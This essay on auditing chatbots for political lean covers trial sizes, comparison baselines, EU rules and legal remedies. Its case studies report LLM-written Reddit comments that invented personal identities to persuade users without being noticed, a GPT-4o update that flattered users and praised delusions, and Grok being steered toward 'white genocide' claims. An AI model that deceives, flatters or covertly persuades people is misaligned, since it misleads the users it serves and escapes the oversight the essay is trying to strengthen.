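To measure a chatbot's effect on opinions, auditors randomly assign volunteers to use either the chatbot as it is or a version without the suspected lean, and later ask both groups about a policy, such as a tax. The groups start out alike on average, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the chatbot. Comparing people who chose their own chatbots can't establish this, because their opinions may have affected their choice. If Republicans prefer Grok, its users will be more conservative than ChatGPT's whatever either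 chatbot tells them.

The number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent threshold, at which chance alone would produce a false alarm in one trial out of twenty. The 0.84 adds enough people to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that really exists. The 2 is there because the averages of both groups are uncertain.

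The formula gives about 121 people per group for an effect of 0.36 SD, which Kalla found after one openly persuasive conversation, and about 13,600 for 0.034 SD, his estimate for eight weeks of stealth persuasion. The smaller effect is roughly a tenth of the larger one but takes over a hundred times as many people to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the effect.

Auditors need fewer people if they also ask for each person's opinion at the start. Much of the variation in the final answers comes from people's earlier differences of opinion, and auditors can use the first answers to remove that variation. If the first and final answers have a correlation of $r$, the number of people needed falls from $n$ to $n(1-r^2)$.

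| Correlation between first and last answers | Per group, effect of 0.36 SD | Per group, effect of 0.034 SD |
|---|---|---|
| No first answer | 121 | 13,600 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 10,200 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 4,900 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 2,600 |

Asking a question at the start may make people suspicious or lead them to repeat their answer later. Frantzi and colleagues therefore asked their question about feminism alongside two others, on social media and climate change. Auditors can also ask the question weeks in advance.

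The formula also gives the size of effect that a study could have missed. If its groups were equal, Kalla's experiment had about 1,053 people in each. That gave it an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 SD, or 0.07 SD using first answers that correlate at 0.8 with the last. An operator that found no effect in a trial of this size could rule out a large effect but not a small one.

An audit needs far fewer people if all of them raise the topic. If only one user in ten asks about the tax, an effect of 0.34 SD on those who ask shrinks to 0.034 SD over the whole group, and the audit needs 13,600 people per group. If the operator assigned users to a version when they first asked, about 136 per group would be enough.

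An operator with millions of users could easily run even the larger trial. An outside researcher who paid each volunteer $10 would spend $272,000 on two groups of 13,600, and would still need the operator's help to get a version of the chatbot without the lean. Such a trial can avoid exposing anyone to extra persuasion by removing an existing lean for half the volunteers. It would show how much difference the removal made, but not which sentences had influenced people.

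### A lean relative to what?

An auditor has to compare a chatbot with some baseline to say that it leans, and the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that 60 per cent of the arguments in a chatbot's answers about the second-homes tax favour the tax. All the findings in the table are invented.

| Standard of comparison | What the auditor finds | Verdict on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
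| An encyclopedia | 50% of the arguments in its article favour the tax | Leans towards the tax |
| Expert opinion | 80% of economists support the tax | Leans against the tax |
| The public's views | 45% of voters support the tax | Leans towards the tax |
| An earlier version | 70% of its arguments favoured the tax | Has moved against the tax |
| Opposing requests | It writes equally good letters for and against | Doesn't lean |

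An encyclopedia is easy to consult, but it may have a slant of its own, as with Wikipedia in Shu and colleagues' experiment.

Expert opinion is a better standard for questions of fact. If nearly all specialists agree that a vaccine is safe, an answer that gives half its space to the doubters misleads people. But while economists can estimate how much the tax would raise, they have no special authority on whether it is fair to a family with an inherited cottage. It's also unclear that 80 per cent of the arguments should favour the tax just because 80 per cent of economists do.

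Public opinion differs between countries, so an answer about health insurance that seems moderate in Britain may seem left-wing in the United States. A chatbot that reflected the majority would also give less attention to minority views. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's test comes close to using public opinion as its standard, because American readers decided what counted as neutral.

Comparing a model's answers to opposing requests doesn't require locating the political centre, but someone still has to decide which requests are true opposites and which questions have two sides that deserve equal treatment. Anthropic also found it had to limit how closely the two answers must match, because hardly any model would pass if both answers had to put every qualification in the same place.

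OpenAI used its own standard. It wrote reference answers to illustrate the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, and used them to refine the grading. Even these answers didn't get a perfect score. A company that sets its own standard can make it easy to meet, though publishing the standard at least lets others dispute it.

A government could set the standard instead. The Trump administration has demanded that AI be "free from ideological bias", but Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* points out that the administration hasn't explained how to define or measure this. Letting the party in power set the standard is dangerous because that party benefits if its own views count as neutral.

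An earlier version of the same system is the least disputed standard, though comparing against it doesn't establish whether either version is fair. If last year's model favoured the tax more than this year's does, the cause is probably something the operator changed, and auditors can ask the operator about it. The same is true of comparisons with and without memory, or with and without one line of a system prompt. These comparisons miss a lean that has been there from the start, so auditors also need one of the other standards. They can prevent much of the argument over a result by naming the standard in it. An operator can easily dispute that its chatbot is "biased", but would find it harder to dispute that the chatbot now gives fewer arguments for the tax than it did last year.

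### Who can test, and with what access

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose the questions, the standard and the main grader for their own tests, and decided what to publish. They also had political and commercial reasons to look neutral. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic released its results as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

Anthropic's results are more credible because it reported higher scores for two competitors than for its own models and let others rerun the test. But it also trains and instructs Claude to be even-handed in the way the test measures. A high score shows that the training and instructions work on the kind of request tested, and only different questions can show whether they work on other requests. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its estimate of bias in real conversations, because only OpenAI has the conversations.

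European law gives outsiders some access. The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it can search the web. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, describes this as the first such designation for an AI chatbot. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses, including to elections, and undergo an independent audit every year. Breaches can bring fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

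Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that the companies choose their own auditors. The companies also pay these auditors, although the DSA bars firms from auditing a company if they have recently sold it other services related to the subject of the audit. The auditors check whether the company has met its legal duties. They might examine how OpenAI assessed the risk of a political lean, but the law doesn't require them to measure the lean themselves.

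Researchers may be better placed to do that. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that vetted researchers can request internal data to study risks to society. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Unvetted researchers can get only data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. That works well for public posts on a social network, but a chatbot shows each answer to only one user.

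The DSA could also help auditors look for a commercial lean. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 markets in August 2026, and will have to publish a searchable record of them. Auditors could use this record to see who advertises, and then test OpenAI's promise that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

It is less certain whether any of this applies to ordinary chat. ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, and OpenAI's response to the designation, quoted in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* (2026), refers specifically to "ChatGPT search". Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped prepare the DSA, warns that the chatbot also poses risks that the strictest duties don't cover, according to Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT je podle EU vyhledávač*. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a way the duties could still cover chat, because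 OpenAI must also assess systems related to its search engine, and the chat function is arguably one.

If the narrow reading prevails and the man with the chatbot asks about the tax twice, the DSA would clearly cover an answer for which ChatGPT searched the web, but might not cover one it gave without searching. OpenAI's own bias test has the opposite gap because it left out answers that depend on web search.

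The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the underlying models. It is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most powerful models for "harmful manipulation", which roughly means the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. The code mentions influence that people can't reasonably detect, so a model able to persuade millions of people covertly should fall within it. An accidental lean in favour of a tax probably doesn't, because it isn't strategic.

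The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. They assess how much harm a model could do, not which way a finished chatbot leans. After a model passes their tests, an operator can still give it a slanted system prompt.

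## Turning a finding into a challenge

An audit may establish that a chatbot's answers favour the second-homes tax, but somebody then has to hold the operator responsible and demand a remedy, the steps that Felstiner and colleagues call blaming and claiming. The obvious person to do this is a user whose opinion the chatbot changed, though such a user can rarely prove that the chatbot changed it, even with a perfect audit.

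### Why one user's claim fails

Suppose that 50 per cent of a chatbot's users would have supported the tax without the lean, that 51 per cent support it with the lean, and that nobody moved the other way. Of every 51 supporters, 50 would have supported the tax anyway. The chance that a particular supporter owes the opinion to the chatbot is therefore

$$\frac{51-50}{51} \approx 2\%$$

Civil courts in English-speaking countries normally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, meaning a probability above 50 per cent. For a supporter with only the audit to rely on, the probability is about 2 per cent. Among 30 million users, 15.3 million supporters might have a claim, but only 300,000 of them really would, and there would be no way to tell which.

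More generally, if an influence raises support from $s_0$ to $s_1$, the share of supporters who hold their view because of it is $(s_1-s_0)/s_1$. This share exceeds one half only if support more than doubles. If half the users already support the tax, support can't more than double, even if the chatbot converts every opponent.

The same calculation gives a different result for the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, where persuasion was much stronger. The table compares their persuasive chatbots with the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first.

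| Influence | Share without it | Share with it | Share of supporters or buyers who owe their choice to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight lean towards the tax (invented) | 50% | 51% | 2% |
| Lean towards an idea hardly anyone held (invented) | 1% | 3% | 67% |
| Subtle sales chatbot | 26.8% | 40.7% | 34% |
| Blunt sales chatbot | 26.8% | 61.2% | 56% |

Unlike a customer of the subtle chatbot, a customer of the blunt one could say that it probably changed her choice. An operator that tones down its chatbot's persuasion makes that persuasion harder to notice and harder to sue over.

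These percentages are minimums. If the lean won over 11 users in every 100 and put off another 10, support would still rise by only one point, but 22 per cent of supporters would hold their view because of the chatbot. The man with the chatbot might also have evidence of his own, such as an old email opposing the tax, which would show that he changed his mind but not why. Even if he could prove the cause, it is hard to say what he has lost by supporting a tax.

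A complaint about the lean itself avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on what happened to any one user. Three cases from 2025 show how such complaints have fared so far.

### Invented lives on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted replies written by LLMs. For some replies, the LLM had a profile of the poster, including age, ethnicity and politics, which another LLM had guessed from the person's old posts. According to the researchers' unreviewed draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), 18 per cent of these replies earned a delta, compared with 17 per cent of LLM replies written without a profile and 3 per cent of ordinary human replies. These rates exclude more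 than half of the posts the researchers had answered, because those posts were later deleted.

People who awarded a delta knew which reply had persuaded them, but not that the personal history in it was invented. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and another claimed to be a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of these comments. In 43 per cent, the writer claimed an identity, such as a profession or a nationality. Appeals to personal experience appeared in 65 per cent and references to outside sources in 75 per cent, but claims to formal credentials in only 4 per cent. Disagreement appeared in 93 per cent and some agreement in 73 per cent, so at least 66 per cent must have combined the two. About 44 per cent used a vivid example to suggest that something was common. Another LLM assigned these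 labels, and the two human annotators who checked the vivid-example labels mostly agreed with it. The evidence is weaker for Jaidka and Ahmed's conclusion that the accounts appealed to authority far more than people on the forum do, because the human comments come from earlier studies, not from the same discussions.

A reader can question whether one vivid example proves anything, but can't check whether an anonymous commenter really works in technology. People lie on anonymous forums too, but a few researchers could give dozens of accounts whatever life story suited the argument.

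The draft says that users never raised concerns that an AI had written the comments. Reddit's spam filters did block 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of a news report. This matches the 13 accounts that the moderators later listed as still active. But Reddit said it had not known about the experiment, so the filters seem to have caught the accounts without anyone working out what they were for.

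The moderators found out because the researchers told them in March, as a step in the study their university had approved. AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces the moderators' announcement of 26 April, which says they had asked the university for a public apology, a review of how the study got approval, stricter oversight, and a rule that researchers must get moderators' permission first. They had also asked it to advise against publication.

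The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter checks, including coordination with online communities. It refused to oppose publication because, in its view, the study had yielded important insights at minimal risk. Then the moderators went public, and Reddit's chief legal officer announced "formal legal demands". The researchers decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. They also apologised and stopped using the data, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports. The university said that the decision not to publish was the researchers' own, but the timing suggests that publicity stopped publication after the formal complaint had failed to.

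The complaint came after the influence had ended, so it could only affect what the researchers did with the results and how the university would treat the next study.

### A flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released and then withdrew an over-agreeable version of GPT-4o. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial liked it and none of the launch checks tested for sycophancy. It expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it.

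OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April 2025. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users, AI experts and former executives soon reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, even delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

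No outside body ordered any of this. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to announce even subtle changes. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company was exploring "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. OpenAI made these commitments to its users but remained the judge of whether it had kept them.

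### An instruction to Grok

On 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed the instructions of the company's chatbot Grok. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service. Users of X, the social network where Grok posts its answers publicly, noticed and shared screenshots, as The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025) reports.

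Newsday (2025) reports that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok herself. She uploaded a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Chatbots' answers normally vary, but Grok kept making nearly identical points. She concluded that someone had hard-coded them and mistakenly made the topic come up more often than intended.

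Critics wanted an explanation, and nearly two days after the change xAI said the employee had bypassed its review process. It promised to prevent anyone from changing the prompt without review, and to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI also promised a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

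xAI soon appeared to fall short of its promise to publish Grok's system prompts. In July, it blamed a line in the system prompt for a series of antisemitic posts by Grok, but the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line did not appear in the published history. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited the company with regularly releasing its prompts. But in September 2026, xAI's GitHub page for the prompts showed no update since 18 November 2025. In April 2026, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. It looks as though xAI let the practice lapse and no outside body could hold it to its promise.

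### Did users catch only the crude cases?

Users exposed the flattery and the South African answers within days, but the Reddit accounts posted arguments for four months without anyone on the forum suspecting an AI. This suggests that people tend to notice influence only when it is clumsy.

A later episode with Grok complicates that. Fortune (2025) reported in July that users were accusing the chatbot of shifting to the right, and that an expert had pointed to a change in its system prompt. A political slant in answers to political questions was less bizarre than bringing up genocide in a conversation about baseball. Some answers were still blunt, such as one that called electing more Democrats "detrimental".

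The New York Times then tested the users' impression. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains that reporters put 41 questions from a political survey to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, the answers to more than half had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The users were therefore right about the main direction but had missed the smaller shift to the left. A version of Grok without these prompts gave more neutral answers, which suggests that the prompts caused the shifts.

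In every case that users caught, they had something to compare the answers with. ChatGPT had been less flattering the week before, and an answer about South Africa didn't fit a question about baseball. People on r/changemyview had never encountered the commenters before, so they had no earlier behavior to compare. Users of a chatbot that has leaned the same way since its launch also have no earlier version to compare it with.

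These cases also can't show how often users miss an influence, because they include only influences that someone exposed. The Reddit experiment would probably still be unknown if the researchers hadn't disclosed it.

### Complaining on other people's behalf

Kaminski and Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people should have an individual right to contest important decisions made by AI, in addition to general regulation. They model it on due process, the principle that the state must hear people before it takes something from them. They compare existing procedures by asking whether the law sets definite steps or a looser standard, and whether it gives people only a hearing or also substantive grounds on which to win. Such a right would help the woman who was refused a loan, who could demand a reply by a fixed date and argue that the bank had used a forbidden criterion. It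 would not help the man with the chatbot, because nobody has made a decision about him.

Nathalie Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the Individual*, distinguishes harm to individuals and groups from harm to society, meaning damage to a shared interest such as democracy, which can occur even if no single person loses enough to go to court. Someone challenging unnoticed persuasion by AI might complain of this societal harm. Smuha's model is environmental law, which often lets people obtain information about a polluting plant, and sometimes challenge its permit, without proving that it made them ill. For AI, she proposes impact assessments open to public comment, independent monitoring, and rights to information, participation and access to the courts that don't depend on individual harm.

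European law already contains parts of this. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the national authority. The EU's Representative Actions Directive lets approved bodies, such as consumer organisations, ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without proving that any consumer lost money or that the company acted intentionally. That solves the problem of the 2 per cent, because the court doesn't need to know whose mind changed. But the practice must still break a law, and a lean in a chatbot's political answers is not in itself unlawful.

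An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints and can often open an inquiry without one, could act earlier, while users have only suspicions. In the book experiment, reports of bias were only about 4 percentage points more common with the subtle chatbot than with the one that merely listed sponsored books first, so a single complaint is weak evidence. But surveying about 1,140 customers of shops using each kind of chatbot would give the ombudsman an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size. The ombudsman could then demand the records and commission a proper test. A survey would be more reliable than counting complaints, since a scandal in the news might prompt people to complain about every chatbot.

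### The European ban on manipulation

The strictest rule a complainant could invoke is Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which bans certain kinds of manipulation. Breaches can bring fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Jaidka and Ahmed describe the ban as covering manipulative techniques that materially distort behaviour and impair informed decisions. The article also requires significant harm, and a practice must meet all its tests to be banned.

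The table applies them to the lean towards the tax and to a hypothetical fraud, in which an operator has its chatbot use made-up statistics to frighten elderly people into selling their cottages cheaply to a business partner.

| Test in Article 5(1)(a) | The cottage fraud | An unintended lean |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Yes, it invents statistics | Probably not, if the facts are true and nobody chose the slant |
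| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to decide in an informed way | Yes | Doubtful, since the effect on each person is slight |
| People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Yes, they sell | Perhaps, if a few vote differently |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to a person or group | Yes, they lose money | Doubtful |

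Some of the wording favours a complainant. An effect is enough for the second test, so a complainant need not prove that the operator intended any distortion. The Act's preamble adds that the operator need not intend the harm, and that harm can accumulate over time. Because the article mentions groups, evidence from a randomised trial might count even though it identifies no individual victim. A secret instruction to favour the tax would be more likely to meet the first test than an accidental bias.

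Proving significant harm remains the greatest obstacle. The preamble mainly mentions harm to health and to financial interests. If the lean decided a referendum, owners of second homes would have to pay the tax, but a regulator that called this a harm would be taking sides on the tax. The regulator could instead say that the harm was to the vote itself, the kind of societal interest Smuha has in mind, but Article 5(1)(a) doesn't mention that interest.

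The Reddit case shows how much people can disagree about harm even when the deception is plain. The researchers maintained that their bots had done little harm, while the moderators thought the bots had harmed a community that people trusted to be human. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if its members no longer trusted one another to be real (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

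### What a successful challenge should change

| Remedy | Must anyone know whose view changed? | Effect on past influence | Effect on future users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting particular answers | No | Small, if each sentence was true | None, unless the cause goes too |
| Notice to those exposed | No, only who used the chatbot and when | Lets people reconsider | May make them warier |
| A changed default | No | None | Reduces the lean for everyone |
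| Compensation | Yes, unless everyone exposed gets a share | Pays for a loss without restoring the earlier view | Gives operators a reason to check |

An operator can correct a false statement, such as an invented award for a book, but a lean is harder to correct because it may not involve any false sentence. The operator could try to compensate by leaning the other way for a while, but it would then be steering new users as it had steered earlier ones.

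Notifying people respects them, but it may not restore their earlier opinions. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' study, debriefing did not undo the shift in writers' opinions. In Salvi and colleagues' study, most shoppers who had kept their book still kept it after being debriefed. Notifying people is still worthwhile because it allows those who want to complain to do so.

People can best turn a finding into a challenge if they can reread what influenced them. For this reason, the moderators of r/changemyview left up the AI's comments from accounts that Reddit hadn't already removed. Reddit later deleted those comments too, but it let the moderators release an archive, which allowed Jaidka and Ahmed to study the tactics. Grok's answers about South Africa also disappeared. Deleting such material stops it from reaching more people, but it also destroys what earlier readers would need to reconsider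 their views.

Changing the model's default behavior is the best remedy for diffuse influence, because it reaches every user without anyone having to identify those affected. When OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, it did so for users who had complained, users who had noticed nothing and users who had enjoyed the flattery. A new default does not undo changes of opinion that have already happened, although the experiments on single conversations suggest that much of the change fades.

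Compensation makes sense mainly for sales. If a shop refunded everyone who bought a sponsored book from the blunt chatbot, more than half of the money would go to people whose choice the persuasion had changed. A payment to each supporter of the tax would almost always go to someone whose opinion the persuasion had not changed. A fine would be simpler, and would give other operators a reason to test their chatbots before someone else did.

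### When complaints create a lean

A body that can order changes to what a chatbot tells millions of people itself has the kind of power it is supposed to check. Two of the 2025 cases suggest this risk is real, because in both the company had responded to feedback in a way that made its chatbot worse.

Users can complain about an answer by giving it a thumbs-down. OpenAI added such ratings to GPT-4o's training to make the model serve users better, but thinks they probably contributed to its flattery. In June 2025, a user complained that Grok was too progressive because it had said that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier, a claim that The Decoder notes several studies support. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, promised a fix. After new instructions in July, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. The user got a remedy from someone with the power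 to change the chatbot, although nobody had first established that the original answer was wrong.

An official body would have more formal procedures but could go wrong in similar ways. It would hear most from organised groups, and it might investigate only the leans its own staff objected to. If the government appointed its members, operators might learn to please the government. A body that heard only from owners of second homes could make every chatbot in the country slightly hostile to the tax. This would be harder to escape than one operator's lean, because switching chatbots wouldn't help.

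Limits on its powers would reduce this danger. The body could order an operator to test a suspected lean, publish the result and any relevant instruction, and either change the default or give public reasons for keeping it. It would not dictate what the chatbot should say about the tax. It could choose some of the topics at random, so that the loudest complainants didn't determine everything it tested. Its orders would be public and open to appeal. Courts could keep stronger powers for deception and proven harm.

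The drawback is that an operator could admit to a lean, defend it and keep it. That would be a weak outcome for someone who thinks the lean is wrong. But users, journalists and rival companies would then know about the lean and could dispute the operator's reasons for it. That is more than xAI's critics had in the two days before the company explained what had happened to Grok.

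## When the influence changes what people would object to

Every remedy for a chatbot's lean depends on someone thinking the lean is wrong. An operator could publish everything about its chatbot's influence and still hear no complaints, because the influence has changed the values people use to judge it.

Suppose an operator announces that its chatbot encourages people to judge decisions by their results and care less whether anyone consulted them first. A man who has used the chatbot for two years reads the announcement. He thinks it over and decides that the results have been good, since he is better informed and worries less. Two years ago he would have objected that nobody had asked him, but he no longer thinks that matters much, so he has no complaint.

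He knows that the influence exists, whose it is and which way it pushes, so it meets the visibility precondition. He may even have an ombudsman to write to. But the argument for the precondition depends on the assumption that an influence doesn't change people's sense of what counts as a wrong, and this influence has changed his.

A mild version of the problem may be common. In Jakesch and colleagues' writing experiment, people seldom noticed that the assistant was unbalanced when it agreed with them. An influence that wins people over may therefore also come to look fair to them, though the experiment did not test whether the assistant changed what people regard as unfair.

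Pettit asks whether people can keep challenging power so that he doesn't have to ask where their opinions came from. This works as long as they bring their own standards to the challenge. If the chatbot supplied the man's standards, his silence may show only that the chatbot's influence worked. To find out, we would have to ask why he stopped caring about being consulted, and so where his opinions came from, which is the question Pettit's theory was meant to avoid.

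He could check his new attitude against his other values, such as honesty. But the chatbot may have affected those too. If he checks honesty against something else, the same doubt arises, and he will never reach a value that nobody influenced.

### Power that prevents grievances

Steven Lukes (2005) argues in *Power* that the most effective power prevents conflict from arising. He first made the argument in 1974, against two other ways of studying power. Robert Dahl had looked at who got their way in New Haven when people openly disagreed. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added that powerful people can keep an issue from coming up for decision, but they thought a researcher had to find somebody with a grievance before claiming this had happened. Lukes added a third dimension, in which power prevents grievances by shaping what people perceive, believe and want.

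His main example comes from Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. The towns were equally polluted and had similar populations, but East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962. US Steel had built and dominated Gary, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. For years, US Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep anyone in Gary from raising the issue. When campaigners did approach its executives, they agreed that pollution was terrible but did nothing.

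To blame this on US Steel, Lukes has to show that people in Gary would otherwise have acted differently. He assumes that people would rather not be poisoned, at least if they can have clean air without losing their jobs, and he points to what similar people did in East Chicago. The comparison is only suggestive, because Gary also had a strong party organisation, which may have kept the issue quiet. The correlations that Crenson found across 51 cities were also mostly weak.

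Lukes also thinks that a company can exercise power without knowing it, if it could have found out. A drug company exercises power over its customers if it sells a dangerous drug and could have discovered the danger. Tobacco companies did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. By this standard, an accidental lean can be an exercise of power if the operator could have tested for it.

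Few people would dispute that clean air is in their interest, but most political cases are harder. Lukes has to claim that people can have real interests they don't recognise, and critics ask how he knows what those are. Colin Hay complained in 1997 that this treats an ordinary person as "an ideological dupe" whose true interests an academic can see from an ivory tower. Lukes replies that the people themselves should decide, through the choices they make when relatively free of the power in question. Another critic, Benton, had already objected that an outsider still has to judge when people are free enough, and whether some third party is now influencing them instead.

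Lukes now accepts that there is no single correct list of real interests, because what counts as one depends on what a researcher is trying to explain. That is a reasonable position for a social scientist, but it means an operator accused of harming its users' real interests could answer that its critic had chosen a convenient definition.

Other critics doubt that people who stay silent have been won over. James Scott argued that slaves, serfs and untouchables mostly pretended to accept their position because it was dangerous to do otherwise. Lukes agrees that many did, but points out that Scott's evidence comes from societies that used open force. A chatbot user has little to fear from complaining, so one who doesn't complain is probably not pretending.

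### Sour grapes

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it has adjusted in this way to what a person can get. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, the adjustment is unconscious and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

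Elster argues against the utilitarian idea that an arrangement is just if it satisfies people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster adds that if wants adapted perfectly, any arrangement would satisfy them, so the theory would give no grounds for choosing between arrangements.

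People could adapt in the same way to having nowhere to complain. If every chatbot slanted its answers and every operator ignored objections, users might decide that an impartial chatbot wasn't worth having. They would then say in a survey that they were content.

Lukes cites a case from the economist Amartya Sen. In a survey in India in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, 48.5 per cent of widowers said that they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although women were considerably worse off in health and nutrition. Doctors could check the widows' answers by examining them, but no examination can show how much the man with the chatbot ought to mind that he was never consulted.

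Adapting is often sensible, as when a man of forty gives up hope of becoming a professional footballer. Elster therefore separates adaptive preferences from changes that people make deliberately. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy but finds Elster's explanation inadequate. Colburn argues that they undermine it because the influence behind them is covert, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of it. This fits the fox, who could hardly go on calling the grapes sour after admitting why he did so, but not the man who read the operator's notice and still had no complaint.

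Saying that someone's preferences are not really their own can also be dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that autonomy is often thought to protect people from being overruled for their own good. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) criticises theories on which people are autonomous only if their social conditions meet some moral standard, and argues that such theories lead to perverse conclusions about the limits of paternalism. For example, people who are already oppressed could lose their protection against being overruled. A regulator that ignored the man's opinion because a chatbot had shaped it would treat him in much the same way.

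### Accepting a view after learning its history

It may be better to tell people how they came to hold a view and let them decide whether to keep it. The philosopher John Christman proposes a test of this kind in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*. A person is not autonomous with respect to a trait if learning how she acquired it would make her disavow it. His example is a revolutionary who has suppressed the memory of being kidnapped and tortured, and who then discovers that this is the only reason she is devoted to her cause. If that discovery would make her reject the cause, her devotion is not autonomous.

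The test applies to the trait, not the process that produced it. A man may think his parents were too strict and still be happy with the character they gave him. He might have failed Christman's earlier conditions, quoted in Mele (1993), *History and Personal Autonomy*, which depended on whether the person would have resisted the process. Under the newer version, a shopper who resents a chatbot's sales methods but is glad of the book can still pass.

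The shoppers in the book experiment who kept their book after the debriefing may have had a good reason, or the chatbot's praise may still have been affecting them. Lukes sees a similar puzzle in all rational persuasion. The persuader causes the other person to change her mind, but she accepts the persuader's reasons, so the change also seems to be her own doing. Lukes sees no way to resolve this.

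Continued acceptance is least informative when the influence is strong. Suppose we think it equally likely that a woman holds a view for good reasons or only because of a chatbot, and that 90 per cent of people with good reasons would keep such a view after disclosure. If only 45 per cent of people with no reason except the chatbot would keep it, then her keeping it makes good reasons twice as likely as the alternative:

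$$\frac{0.90}{0.45} = 2$$

If the influence is strong enough that 90 per cent of them would keep it too, the ratio is 1 and we learn nothing from her answer. Rejection is usually more informative, but someone angry about having been manipulated may also reject a true view.

Christman tries to prevent a regress by requiring that nothing distort the reflection itself. He mentions distortions from drugs, intimidation, and an education that severely limited a person's chances to raise questions. The chatbot in the example did none of these things. Someone would need a standard for deciding whether a gradual change in the man's values counts as a distortion.

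Reflection can also mislead people when nobody has manipulated them. Christman's example is Jude in Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who is plainly in love with his cousin but thinks about his feelings and concludes that they are only friendly concern.

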